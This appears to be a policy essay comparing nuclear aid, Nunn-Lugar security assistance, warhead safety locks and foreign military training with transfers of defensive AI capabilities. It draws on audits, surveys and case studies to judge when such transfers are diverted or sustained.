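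Miller's explanation for the weak link is political. Reactors attract spies and inspectors because they are large, visible and full of foreign equipment. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing the bomb, analysts underestimated about 15% of the programmes in countries with power reactors and overestimated 48%. In countries without power reactors, they underestimated about 52% and overestimated 15%. Analysts seem to have been more suspicious of countries with reactors, but their assessments of those countries were not much more accurate. The United States also imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with an energy programme was pursuing weapons, compared with 9% for countries without one.

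The other restraint is dependence on foreign fuel. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, and when Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. At a 1977 meeting about American demands over Taiwan's nuclear programme, most Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the same period, partly under a similar threat. In both cases the United States could also withdraw security guarantees and other aid, so fuel alone may not have been enough.

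In Sweden, the two effects worked against each other. Sweden began its civil programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons, which fits Fuhrmann's argument. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on heavy water from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. The cheaper alternative was a type of reactor that needed American fuel and came with American inspections. This dependence on the United States was one reason Sweden never built the bomb.

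Dependence on foreign supplies did not always restrain weapons programmes. France obtained nuclear weapons before the United States had a firm policy against their spread. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington waived them when other interests became more important. South African leaders thought that giving up the bomb would not end sanctions, because they were also a response to apartheid. A donor's ability to cut off supplies restrains a recipient only if the recipient expects the donor to use that ability, and to resume supplies if the recipient complies.

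Aid can also spread the capacity to build a bomb, which Miller's outcome measure misses. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, and fifteen of them had nuclear energy programmes. Such countries could build a bomb much faster than others, and some research suggests that this gives them bargaining power. Miller accepts that this is not ideal, but points out that a country without a finished weapon cannot start a nuclear war.

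### Why the same aid can look dangerous or safe

Donors and recipients do not choose each other at random. A government that wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civil aid. If many such governments receive aid, it will appear to cause weapons programmes even if it has no effect.

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and that half of those 20, but none of the other 80, will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid. Sixteen of the 20 ask for aid and get it, as do 24 of the other 80. Eight of the 40 recipients then start programmes, or 20%, compared with two of the 60 non-recipients, or about 3%. Aid seems to raise the risk sixfold, even though it has no effect in this example.

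Now suppose that donors are suspicious and refuse 12 of the 16 countries that want a bomb. Two of the 28 recipients (7%) start programmes, compared with eight of the 72 non-recipients (11%). The aid now seems to prevent proliferation, even though it has no effect. Selection of this kind could therefore explain both Fuhrmann's result and the negative sign in Kroenig's footnote.

Suppliers probably favour some states that are more likely to want a bomb and some that are less likely to. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers give civil nuclear aid to strengthen allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. An enemy's enemy is likely to face a military threat, which gives it a reason to want a bomb. An ally may want one less, because the supplier already protects it.

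Kroenig and Miller controlled for rivalries, alliances and wealth, but researchers cannot control for how much a government secretly wants a bomb. Miller considered whether suppliers had kept reactors away from the most dangerous countries, which would hide a real effect. He found attempts to do so in Libya and Iran, and only the Libyan one succeeded. He thought the problem was probably small but could not rule it out.

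Some researchers doubt that any statistical method can solve this problem. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument about the treaty rather than about nuclear aid. Some countries joined because they never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by promising not to build one. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and still others joined under one government and regretted it under the next. All three groups look the same in the data, and the last two have every reason to pose as the first. The article suggests that the treaty's effect may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke for a question that no available data could settle.

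In the best attempt CSIS discusses, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) compared treaty members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, and non-members a 6.65% chance. Governments' hidden wishes would have to matter a great deal to reverse that result. Still, no comparison of this kind fully removes the problem, and aid is arguably harder to study than the treaty because the donor must also choose the recipient.

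The case histories are useful here because they sometimes record what officials wanted and why they changed course, but they cannot show the average effect of nuclear aid. A cautious reading is that help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design probably sped up some bomb programmes, and that the effect of ordinary reactors and training is unknown, including its direction.

### Military training and coups

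Foreign military training raises a similar worry, since officers can use what they learn against their own government. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When Human Capital Threatens the Capitol*, compared 189 countries between 1970 and 2009 to see whether American training was associated with more coup attempts by the military. They focused on two programmes that teach respect for civilian control, which should have made a harmful effect less likely, but still found more coup attempts where the United States had trained more officers.

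Their explanation depends on who ends up with the transferred capacity. A ruler can keep money or equipment away from officers he distrusts, but he cannot take back what they have learned. Training may therefore strengthen the army relative to the government that asked for it. This is diversion by people inside the recipient state, which the nuclear studies do not examine because they treat each state as a single actor.

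Selection bias is a problem here too. The United States may send more trainers to countries that are already unstable, and ambitious officers may be the most likely to win places on foreign courses. Coup attempts are more common than nuclear weapons programmes, so researchers have more cases to analyse, but nobody assigned the training at random.

### Which AI transfers resemble nuclear aid

The nuclear studies are about productive know-how, the ability to make something. The nearest AI equivalents are downloadable model weights, flaw-finding tools and general training in their use, because a recipient can apply them to targets the donor did not intend. Recipients can also pass them on, as China and Pakistan did with enrichment technology. Weights would spread faster, since nobody has to send technicians to keep them working.

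Two differences make the comparison less alarming for AI. Designs for enrichment plants and bombs were secret, so a supplier gave the recipient something it could not easily find elsewhere, whereas attackers can already download fairly capable AI models. Most cyberattacks also do far less harm than a nuclear weapon would, so the same chance of diversion matters less.

Another difference points the other way. The reactors Miller studied were hard to hide, and foreign intelligence agencies watched them. A ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without anyone abroad noticing. Even in the nuclear case, states that avoided reactors and built centrifuges on their own mostly escaped detection.

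Managed access to a model is closer to a supply of reactor fuel. The recipient needs it continuously, the donor can watch how it is used, and either side can lose something if the arrangement ends. The experience of Taiwan and South Korea suggests that such dependence can restrain a government. It would restrain a criminal with a stolen access key much less. The restraint also weakens as suppliers multiply, which Miller feared would happen with reactors as American exporters lost ground. A state that can switch to an open-weight model has less to fear from losing its account.

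Fuhrmann's claim that no aid is proliferation-proof does not extend to every defensive transfer, because the agreements he studied covered reactors, materials and expertise. None of these studies tested aid for guarding existing weapons and material, or for sharing warhead safety devices. A state does not learn to enrich uranium by receiving a lock for its uranium store, and recipients learn equally little about finding flaws from finished patches, warnings and tests that the donor runs itself.

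## Audits and surveys: nuclear security aid to the former Soviet states

Even aid with little risk of diversion, such as a lock for a uranium store, can fail if guards leave the door open or nobody maintains the equipment. The United States paid for locks, alarms and related help in the former Soviet Union for more than two decades, and its auditors inspected some of the results.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia inherited between 18,000 and 25,000 nuclear warheads, along with about 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium. The material is not very radioactive, and one or two people can carry enough for a bomb. Soviet security had relied on watching nuclear workers closely and punishing them severely. In the 1990s the surveillance weakened, wages arrived late, and few sites had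 modern alarms.

The United States responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, also known as Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. It would pay to destroy some weapons, guard the rest and find civilian work for weapons scientists, and it expected to check what the money had bought. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which also had Soviet weapons, agreed in 1992 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads had left by 1996. In 1994 an American team removed about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a poorly guarded warehouse in Kazakhstan.

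The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told legislators in 2003 that this work had cost $6.4 billion over a decade. The Defense Department had helped destroy 463 Russian nuclear submarines, long-range bombers and strategic missiles. A destroyed missile can't be stolen and needs no guards, so this count is better evidence of lasting safety than a count of locks would be. But arms treaties already required Russia to make these cuts, and it might have made many of them later without help.

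### Locks fitted and thefts prevented

The Department of Energy started work to secure Russian nuclear material in 1993. Its teams usually began with "rapid upgrades", which took six to twelve months. The teams bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and introduced a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone handled the material. "Comprehensive upgrades" took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised records.

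By February 2001 the department had worked on buildings holding 192 of the 603 tonnes it considered at risk, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). It had finished work on buildings holding only 86 tonnes, or 14% of the total. GAO told Congress that May that the work had cost about $601 million so far.

These are outputs, and the record does not show how many thefts the aid prevented, which was the outcome that mattered. Only a fifth of Russian sites with weapons-usable material were reporting their stocks to a national database in 2001, so the Russian government could not have checked whether anything was missing. American intelligence analysts said in an *Annual Report to Congress* that they were concerned about how much material could have been diverted over the previous ten years. Better records could make the problem look worse, because a site that weighs its uranium properly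 for the first time may discover an old loss. Seizures also give only partial evidence. In a case that became public in January 2007, Georgian police caught a Russian with about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium, which proved that some material was outside government control but not how much more there was.

Experts could judge whether the equipment would stop a plausible thief. A panel from the department's laboratories reviewed 30 of the 40 Russian sites and concluded that the work was reducing the risk at 22. At Mayak, a plutonium plant, one-tonne interlocking concrete blocks now covered trenches holding more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. At six sites the panel saw little or no benefit. At two of those, the new systems were around the outer perimeter instead of close to the material, and at another the strengthened doors didn't work. The panel rarely visited the sites and relied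 on documents and meetings with the teams that had installed the equipment, which is a reason to treat its favourable verdicts with some caution.

GAO's staff visited nine sites and found problems at three, although employees there presumably knew the auditors were coming. One site left the gate to its central store open and unattended during the day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, the guards did nothing when the auditors set off the metal detectors. The portal monitors there, which scan people and vehicles for nuclear material, were not working, and the alarm cables were exposed and easy to cut. The third site had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but it left some of them empty and kept material in the old ones.

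In 1997 the department asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for a better way to track how well the systems worked. The laboratory developed a scheme covering 30 elements, from access controls to guard performance, but the department decided it was too complicated and took too long to use.

In 2006 the department began measuring progress in buildings instead of tonnes. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (February 2007) found that the department had spent about $1.3 billion and called 175 of 210 buildings "secured", although 51 of the 175 were still waiting for comprehensive upgrades. This was a serious problem because the department considered theft by employees the greatest threat, and these second-stage upgrades provided most of the protection against it. Officials agreed that the measure was confusing and said in January 2007 that they were changing it, but their budget request a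 month later used it again.

An AI company that counted the foreign ministries with accounts, and not the flaws they had repaired, would be making much the same mistake.

### Buildings the Americans could not enter

In 2001 Russia kept American teams out of 104 of the 252 buildings on the department's list. Most of the 104 belonged to the nuclear weapons laboratories. The table uses GAO's figures to compare access in that year with the work finished by September 2006. The comparison is rough because the lists of buildings changed in between.

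| Type of site in Russia | Buildings open to American teams, 2001 | Buildings with all planned upgrades, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons complex | 34 of 127 (27%) | 41 of 124 (33%) |
| Civilian | 78 of 89 (88%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Naval fuel | 36 of 36 (100%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |

Access probably explains only part of the difference, since the weapons buildings were also larger and more complicated. It mattered because a team that cannot see what a building contains does not know how much protection it needs. At Tomsk-7, a team that had not verified the material protected some that would have been of little use to a bomb-maker. Elektrostal made submarine fuel from highly enriched uranium, but Russian officials let the Americans protect only the low-enriched uranium there. At Sarov, the main weapons design laboratory, the Americans handed over equipment for Russian staff to install in closed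 buildings, and the department's panel still considered the risk of theft high.

Russia had understandable reasons for refusing. Its laws protected state secrets, and a foreign team helping to secure a weapons plant would learn a good deal about its weaknesses. A government asked to open its networks to a foreign AI company's security testers would face a similar choice.

The two sides found some ways around the limits on access. From 2000 the department would accept photographs and videotape taken before and after the work, a visit by one team member, or a certificate from the site's director. In 2003 GAO saw little reason to expect better access in the near future, but four years later the department had access to almost every site in a joint plan with Rosatom, Russia's atomic energy agency.

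The plan left out two plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. The department believed they held hundreds of tonnes of material. In 2004 the Americans gave senior Russian officials a tour of Pantex, the equivalent plant in Texas, hoping for a return invitation, but Rosatom refused. It also turned down help that required no access, so secrecy cannot have been its only objection.

### Who pays for the repairs

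In 1995 the Department of Energy expected to finish installing equipment by 2002 for $400 million. Five years later its estimate was $2.2 billion, with work continuing until 2020. About a third of the new total was for keeping the systems running and supporting Russia's regulators. The department had assumed that Russia's economy would be stable enough by 2000 for Russia to take over, but the economy collapsed in 1998. There were also about three times as many buildings to protect as the department had first thought.

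At one site with no plan for upkeep, the department finished its work in 1998 and could not get back in from 1999 until 2002. Its officials then found the equipment in severe disrepair, and fixing it cost about $800,000. In Belarus, the department finished the first phase of work at a research centre in 1997, but sanctions then kept it away. A team that returned in 2003 found several weaknesses that needed immediate attention. The problem was not limited to the former Soviet states. Another GAO audit found that a programme that had spent about $108 million protecting radioactive sources around the world had no long-term plan to sustain the improvements.

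Lack of money was only part of the maintenance problem in Russia. In 2006 a deputy head of Rosatom said the country no longer needed American help, but officials at three of the four research institutes GAO visited around that time were worried about paying for maintenance. Both could be right, because a government's money may not reach an institute's repair budget. Russian law also required nuclear security equipment to be certified, and the government might not pay to maintain uncertified equipment. At eight sites, American-funded instruments for measuring nuclear material had no certificate.

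In 2001 GAO recommended long-term monitoring of the new systems, so the department developed a set of cameras that would let Russian officials check that guards were at their posts and following procedures. In 2002 it bought cameras for Rosatom's sites before Rosatom had agreed to have them, and Rosatom then refused. By the end of fiscal year 2006 the department had spent about $270,000 storing and looking after the unused equipment, including 367 cameras.

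Aid can also give a site a reason to keep dangerous material. One American programme paid to convert highly enriched uranium into a form that can't be used in weapons, which should be better than guarding it indefinitely. By the end of 2000 it had converted about 1.6 tonnes but had not completely emptied any building. Staff who worked with the material got higher pay, longer holidays and earlier retirement. Officials at one conversion plant told GAO that other sites were reluctant to send their uranium because they expected more American money if they kept it.

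The department gradually improved its approach to upkeep. Its guidelines, issued in draft in 2004, required each site to have an organisation responsible for security, written procedures, trained staff, a budget based on the full cost of the equipment, spare parts, regular tests, and a way of checking that other changes at the site did not weaken security. Teams also had to plan how each site would take over the costs. They chose more Russian-made equipment, which local staff could repair more easily, and the department built a training and maintenance centre near Murmansk for the Russian military.

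These conditions are sensible, but the auditors inferred them mostly from failures, and nobody compared sites that met them with similar sites that did not. The disrepair after the three-year lockout is good evidence that an unplanned handover can fail, but weaker evidence that a planned one will succeed.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay at home

Securing nuclear material could not stop an unpaid weapons designer from selling what he knew. In 1994 the Department of Energy began supplementing the pay of former Soviet weapons scientists and helping them find permanent civilian jobs. The department said that by April 2007 it had supported more than 16,770 people and helped create 2,790 jobs.

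GAO examined these claims in a separate audit from December 2007, also called *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). It found complete payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472 (54%) claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The participants included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who would have had little time to work on Soviet weapons. The department's rules required at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects broke this rule.

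The 97 projects were not a random sample, and the scientists reported their own backgrounds. Some may have hidden weapons work, since three American laboratory officials believed that Russian law made it illegal to ask about it. Others had a reason to exaggerate it, because the programme was meant to fund scientists with weapons experience. The true share could be higher or lower than 54%, but the evidence from the scientists' ages is less open to doubt.

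The lists of participants also changed after approval. One project's proposal listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152, and GAO found no sign in the files that the department had checked the extra names. The department had also reported 350 new jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there told GAO that only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time.

Officials at ten institutes in Russia and Ukraine said the money helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists. That may have been good for research, but Congress had not funded the programme for that purpose, and it could have helped to keep weapons institutes going. Some American laboratory officials defended supporting younger scientists, arguing that older colleagues can pass on their expertise. That argument would justify continuing the programme indefinitely. The State Department, which ran a similar programme,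 had a test for deciding when an institute no longer needed help, but the Department of Energy was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that had passed it.

### Would the scientists have gone?

Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed Russian scientists to find out whether such payments changed their intentions. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reported that about a fifth of them would consider working in a "rogue" state.

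The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of Ball's December 2004 lecture, gives more details. The survey covered more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half the scientists had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. The atomic energy ministry kept the survey team out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

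Overall, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not. With half the sample in each group, the overall share should be about 18.5%, though weighting or missing answers might explain the gap. If the survey had been a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference would be about 7 to 19 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The interval should be wider because colleagues at the same institute tend to resemble each other.

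Ball concluded that "the programs work". The comparison gives her some support. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than people who had won only Russian ones, which strengthens her case because both groups had won some kind of competition. But Western grants may have gone to scientists who already had foreign colleagues, better prospects or stronger objections to working for such governments. One of the Western grant programmes being evaluated also funded the survey, and scientists hoping for another grant had good reason not to admit that they might move to North Korea.

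The survey question was also ambiguous and hypothetical. It asked about moving to one of these countries to work in one's field, which did not necessarily mean weapons work, and respondents did not have to weigh a real offer, uproot a family or get past the Russian security services. Actual behaviour looked less alarming. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen.

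The survey could also have understated the danger, because a scientist whom a grant persuades to stay can still pass on what he knows to foreign students who come to him. Parrish and Robinson (2000) pointed out that expertise increasingly leaked through the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

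### After Russia ended the cooperation

The agreement that gave Nunn-Lugar its legal basis in Russia expired in June 2013. Work on nuclear material continued under another agreement until December 2014, when Russia stopped nearly all of it in response to American sanctions over Ukraine. There had been earlier signs of trouble. In 2010 GAO questioned how committed Russia's leaders were to the cooperation, and WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reported that Russia had signalled for more than a year that it would leave the international centre that paid former weapons scientists.

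By then Congress had moved the deadline from 2013 to 2018 for Russia to take over upkeep costs, so the break came about three years before the handover was due. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) examined what the US had left at 25 sites. At one, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were incomplete. At another, Russia pulled out before signing contracts for a $1 million guard building closer to the material and a $300,000 update to the alarm software. Some cameras from the early years were already obsolete.

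The sites had nevertheless become better at maintaining their own security. American teams rated each one on the department's seven elements of upkeep. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half. The teams were partly rating the results of their own work, but they had no obvious reason to become more generous over time, and they still gave many sites low scores.

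Almost nothing is publicly known about what happened next. American staff can no longer visit the sites, and Russia refused GAO's requests for interviews. Russian security regulations have improved, partly through American technical advice that continued after 2014, but outsiders cannot tell how well the sites follow the rules. The people GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Russia had replaced the American funding.

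The six independent experts it consulted thought Russian sites had probably maintained their defences against outside attack but were probably neglecting the threat from their own staff. This would be expected if the United States and Russia had never fully agreed on the threat. The Americans worried most about employees, while Russian managers preferred to spend on keeping outsiders out. When cooperation ended, the Russian government did not require sufficient protection against insiders. Managers who don't believe their staff would steal have little reason to repair systems designed to prevent it.

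American law has made it harder to check whether past security improvements in Russia are lasting. Since fiscal year 2015, Congress has largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from paying for new work there. The energy secretary can waive the ban, but since fiscal year 2017 only to deal with an urgent nuclear threat in Russia, and no secretary had done so by the time of GAO's report. The agency told Congress in 2019 that it could not directly monitor the improvements without at least modest new contracts.

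Nuclear security aid can also go through the International Atomic Energy Agency, where it does not depend on relations between two governments. A recipient may find it easier to accept training or equipment from an international body than from a rival. The agency plans this work in four-year periods, most recently 2026 to 2029, and pays for much of it from its Nuclear Security Fund, which is made up of voluntary contributions. Such funding is poorly suited to maintenance, because alarms need spare parts every year and donors may not renew their contributions.

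## Comparative case studies: why some security transfers worked and others failed

A donor can help guard a uranium store without knowing how the recipient's bombs work, but helping to put a lock inside a bomb is much harder without that knowledge. The United States shared such locks with Moscow during the Cold War and again after it, but withheld them from China and Pakistan. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared these four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) to explain the difference.

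The best-known device is the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear warhead. Nobody can arm the warhead without the code, so a stolen warhead is of little use to a thief, and a rogue officer can do little with one in his charge. The earliest versions resembled ordinary combination locks. Later ones sit deep in the warhead's electronics and disable the warhead after several wrong guesses. An environmental sensing device guards against accidents as well as misuse by keeping the warhead inert until sensors register the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration, which don't occur when a warhead is moved by lorry.

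Neither device makes a warhead more destructive. The United States also had a selfish reason to help its main enemy, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

### How Ding compared the four cases

Ding's explanation combines how complex the device was with how much contact the two countries' engineers already had.

| Recipient | Years | Device | Standing contact between engineers | Did the United States share it? |
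|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Little | Yes |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Too little | No |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Yes |

Ding concluded that a government can pass on a simple safety device by explaining the idea, whereas a complex one requires engineers who already work together. The United States offered the Soviet Union something basic, and the transfer worked even though Soviet and American weapons engineers lacked close contact. Russia, China and Pakistan all needed complex devices, and the transfer worked only with Russia, whose engineers did have close contact with the Americans.

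One reason is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that practitioners have but documents do not convey. The Chinese technicians who stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was running supplied this knowledge. Fitting a lock to a warhead also takes a good deal of it. The lock must be where a thief cannot bypass it, and must still open every time a legitimate order arrives. Where to put it depends on the design of the particular warhead, so a general description is of limited use to the recipient.

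The other reason is that both sides fear exposing weaknesses. An American engineer who explains a modern lock may reveal how to defeat it, or how the warhead around it works. The recipient worries about showing its own designs to a rival, and about a hidden back door that would let the donor disable its weapons in a war. Engineers who have worked together on less sensitive problems can more easily agree on what they can discuss and check what they receive. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, two years before Ding's Russian case begins.

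The Soviet case did not need this preparation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

### Other reasons to share or refuse

Political concerns may also explain the same decisions. Helping a country secure its warheads may signal that the donor accepts its arsenal. This objection was strongest for Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is weaker for China, which the treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state.

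Safety devices such as weapon locks may also encourage riskier behaviour. A government that stores warheads and missiles separately for fear of accidents or theft might put them together once it trusts the locks. According to a 2025 RAND commentary, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, US policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had the locks, increasing the overall risk. A donor would have to weigh fewer unauthorised launches against more weapons ready to fire. That balance depends on how the recipient would have stored its weapons without the locks, which the donor may not know.

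A transfer can also hurt the donor's leaders politically at home. American politicians were wary of helping China's military after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and by 1999 members of Congress were accusing China of stealing American warhead secrets. This risk explains the Soviet case less well, because the United States shared the early locks during the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, when helping Moscow could hardly have been popular.

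RAND agrees with Ding that contact between engineers matters, arguing that its absence impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. But a simpler explanation would also fit all four cases in the table: the United States shares safety devices with whoever could do it the most harm. Both transfers went to Moscow, and both refusals were to other countries. Moscow had by far the largest arsenal aimed at the United States, so an accident or theft there was the greatest danger.

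Contact between the scientists may partly have been a result of the willingness to help, as well as a cause of it. Governments decide whether their weapons scientists may meet, and the thaw that let Americans into Russian laboratories also made Washington more willing to share.

Whether the Chinese case supports Ding's argument also depends on what counts as contact. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that scientific cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. American nuclear scientists had therefore already worked with Chinese counterparts by 1990. Ding's argument still holds if only contact about weapons matters, but that is a narrower claim than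 that scientists should get to know each other.

The outcomes of four cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Records of what officials and engineers said at the time can help, because a refusal over secrecy should leave different evidence from a refusal over public opinion. Even with those records, Ding's study explains whether a transfer happened but does not measure whether the locks prevented an unauthorised launch. No such launch is known to have occurred in any of the four countries.

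### When donor and recipient want different things

Both the United States and the recipients in Ding's cases wanted the recipients to have control over their own weapons. Donors of ordinary military aid often cannot count on that much agreement. Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2018) found in *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* that American training, advice and equipment usually produced modest gains in foreign armies' skill.

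Military aid can be treated as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do a job, but the two have different interests and the agent knows more about how hard it is trying. The donor is the principal and usually worries about terrorists or foreign armies. The recipient's ruler may worry more about his own generals, in which case he will not want a skilled and independent army.

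According to Biddle (2017) in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, such rulers give training places to loyalists as a reward, let equipment reach the black market, or use foreign money to replace their own military spending and hand the savings to allies. A few foreign advisers will struggle to notice this. More advisers would notice more of it, but the appeal of aid was that it required only a small presence.

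It is hard to make a ruler reform by threatening to stop aid. Loud threats make him doubt that the donor would rescue him if reform provoked a coup, but he has no reason to reform if the donor promises to stand by him whatever happens. A ruler with a second patron can also play one against the other, as Iraq could with the United States and Iran.

Iraq is the worst of the three cases. The United States spent more than $25 billion on the Iraqi security forces between 2003 and 2011, used tens of thousands of personnel to train and advise them, and had over 100,000 other troops in the country by 2007. In June 2014 the Iraqi army collapsed in Mosul when a much smaller Islamic State force attacked. Biddle attributes the collapse to successive prime ministers wanting a loyal force for a struggle among Shiite factions. Nouri al-Maliki replaced the few apolitical officers the Americans had installed,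 and realistic training became rarer as American troops left.

El Salvador did somewhat better with far less American aid. About $5 billion and fewer than 200 advisers helped its government survive a left-wing insurgency. But the landowning families who ran the country saw American demands for economic reform and a professional army as a threat to their position. Once aid had removed the immediate danger of defeat, they had little reason to make further reforms, and the war continued until a negotiated settlement.

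South Korea's army improved most. It had received American aid before the North invaded in June 1950 but still fought badly. The invasion made conquest a greater danger to President Syngman Rhee than any rival at home. The United States also took unusual control. It commanded Korean forces, put advisers in charge of unit budgets, and ran personnel policy from early 1951 so that competent young officers could rise. It also threatened to withdraw weapons from units that trained badly.

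By January 1953 Korean units held 59% of the front line, met 87% of enemy probes and attacks, and inflicted 50% of enemy casualties. Biddle presents these figures as evidence of improvement. They are a little ambiguous, because the enemy may have attacked Korean units disproportionately in the belief that they were weaker. Better evidence comes from American advisers, who reported steady gains in competence, and from the Korean army's ability to hold off Chinese regulars.

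The Korean case doesn't show that shared interests are enough. Rhee kept asking for a bigger army instead of better training until mid-1951, when further defeats changed his mind. According to the endnotes of *Small footprint, small payoff*, Korean press censorship also helped, because it let the Americans threaten Rhee without provoking a nationalist reaction or weakening his support at home. Few donors would want to rely on censorship, and few recipients would now give a foreign army control of their budgets and promotions.

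The researchers chose the three cases to cover different kinds of war and sizes of mission, so they cannot be used to estimate how often aid fails. Biddle offers some statistics to suggest that conflicts of interest are normal. American military aid tends to go to states that vote against the United States at the United Nations, and to more corrupt states. But the rank correlation with corruption has a magnitude of only 0.14, so corruption accounts for about 2% of the variation in states' aid rankings. Poor alignment may still be common among recipients, but this figure is weak evidence for it.

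### Where military aid went with greater stability

A larger comparison gives a more hopeful result for some countries. In *Assessing Security Cooperation as a Preventive Tool*, McNerney and colleagues (2014) looked for a link between American military cooperation and state fragility. The study covered 107 countries from 1991 to 2008, according to a summary from Hamilton College, where one of the researchers taught (*Trenkov-Wermuth Co-Authors New Study*, 2014). After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that countries that received more cooperation tended to become less fragile.

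Most of the benefit came with the first, small amounts of money. The link between money and lower fragility was stronger in democracies and in states with stronger institutions, and weak or absent in especially fragile states. Education had the strongest link with lower fragility, while money for buying weapons had none.

The study cannot show that aid caused the improvement. The United States may prefer to work with countries that are already becoming more stable, and a state that can spare officers for a foreign course is probably in better shape than one that cannot. The result for education also seems to conflict with Savage and Caverley's finding that American training was associated with more coup attempts. Both could be true, since a fragility score combines many things and a coup attempt is a single event, but the 2014 result does not prove that courses are safe.

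RAND, which published the 2014 study, has since reported that the finding does not hold in every region. Its researchers found in 2018 that security aid was associated with more civil wars in Africa during the Cold War and had little or no net effect on political violence there afterwards. Kleinfeld (2016), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found no correlation between increased security aid and stability in fragile states, and argued that aid fails where a state lacks minimal capacity and excludes much of society.

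This pattern is discouraging for defensive capacity transfer, but it may partly reflect donors' goals. Extra spending produced less capacity when its real purpose was to build friendly relations. A 2015 Congressional Research Service review of cases found that building up foreign forces worked least well for getting the United States out of a war and best for forming alliances and personal ties. RAND's comparison of 29 earlier efforts also found that shared interests strongly predicted success.

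### Which AI defences are like a simple lock

A transfer resembles the early coded locks if the recipient can use it without understanding much about how it works, and if neither side has to reveal much. These conditions matter more than the product's sophistication. Even if an advanced AI model found the flaw that a patch fixes, a hospital only has to install the patch. The table sorts some defensive transfers by these two conditions.

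| Transfer | What the recipient needs to do | What the two sides have to reveal | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for widely used software | Install it and check that nothing breaks | Almost nothing | A simple lock |
| Warning about a method of attack | Work out whether it is exposed, then act | Perhaps how the donor learned of it | A simple lock |
| Managed access to a model, for checking public code | Confirm the flaws and repair them | The recipient's requests, but no secret code | In between |
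| Alarm tuned to a ministry's network | Adjust it for months as staff learn what is normal | The ministry's traffic and habits | A complex device |
| AI test of a power grid's control systems | Work with the testers to avoid causing a blackout | The grid's layout and weak points; some of the testers' methods | A complex device |

The two complex transfers require engineers who already know each other. A donor that offers them after an attack, to a ministry it has never dealt with, is in the same position as the United States was with Pakistan. It could start with patches and warnings, which would do some good immediately and give the two technical teams a reason to talk.

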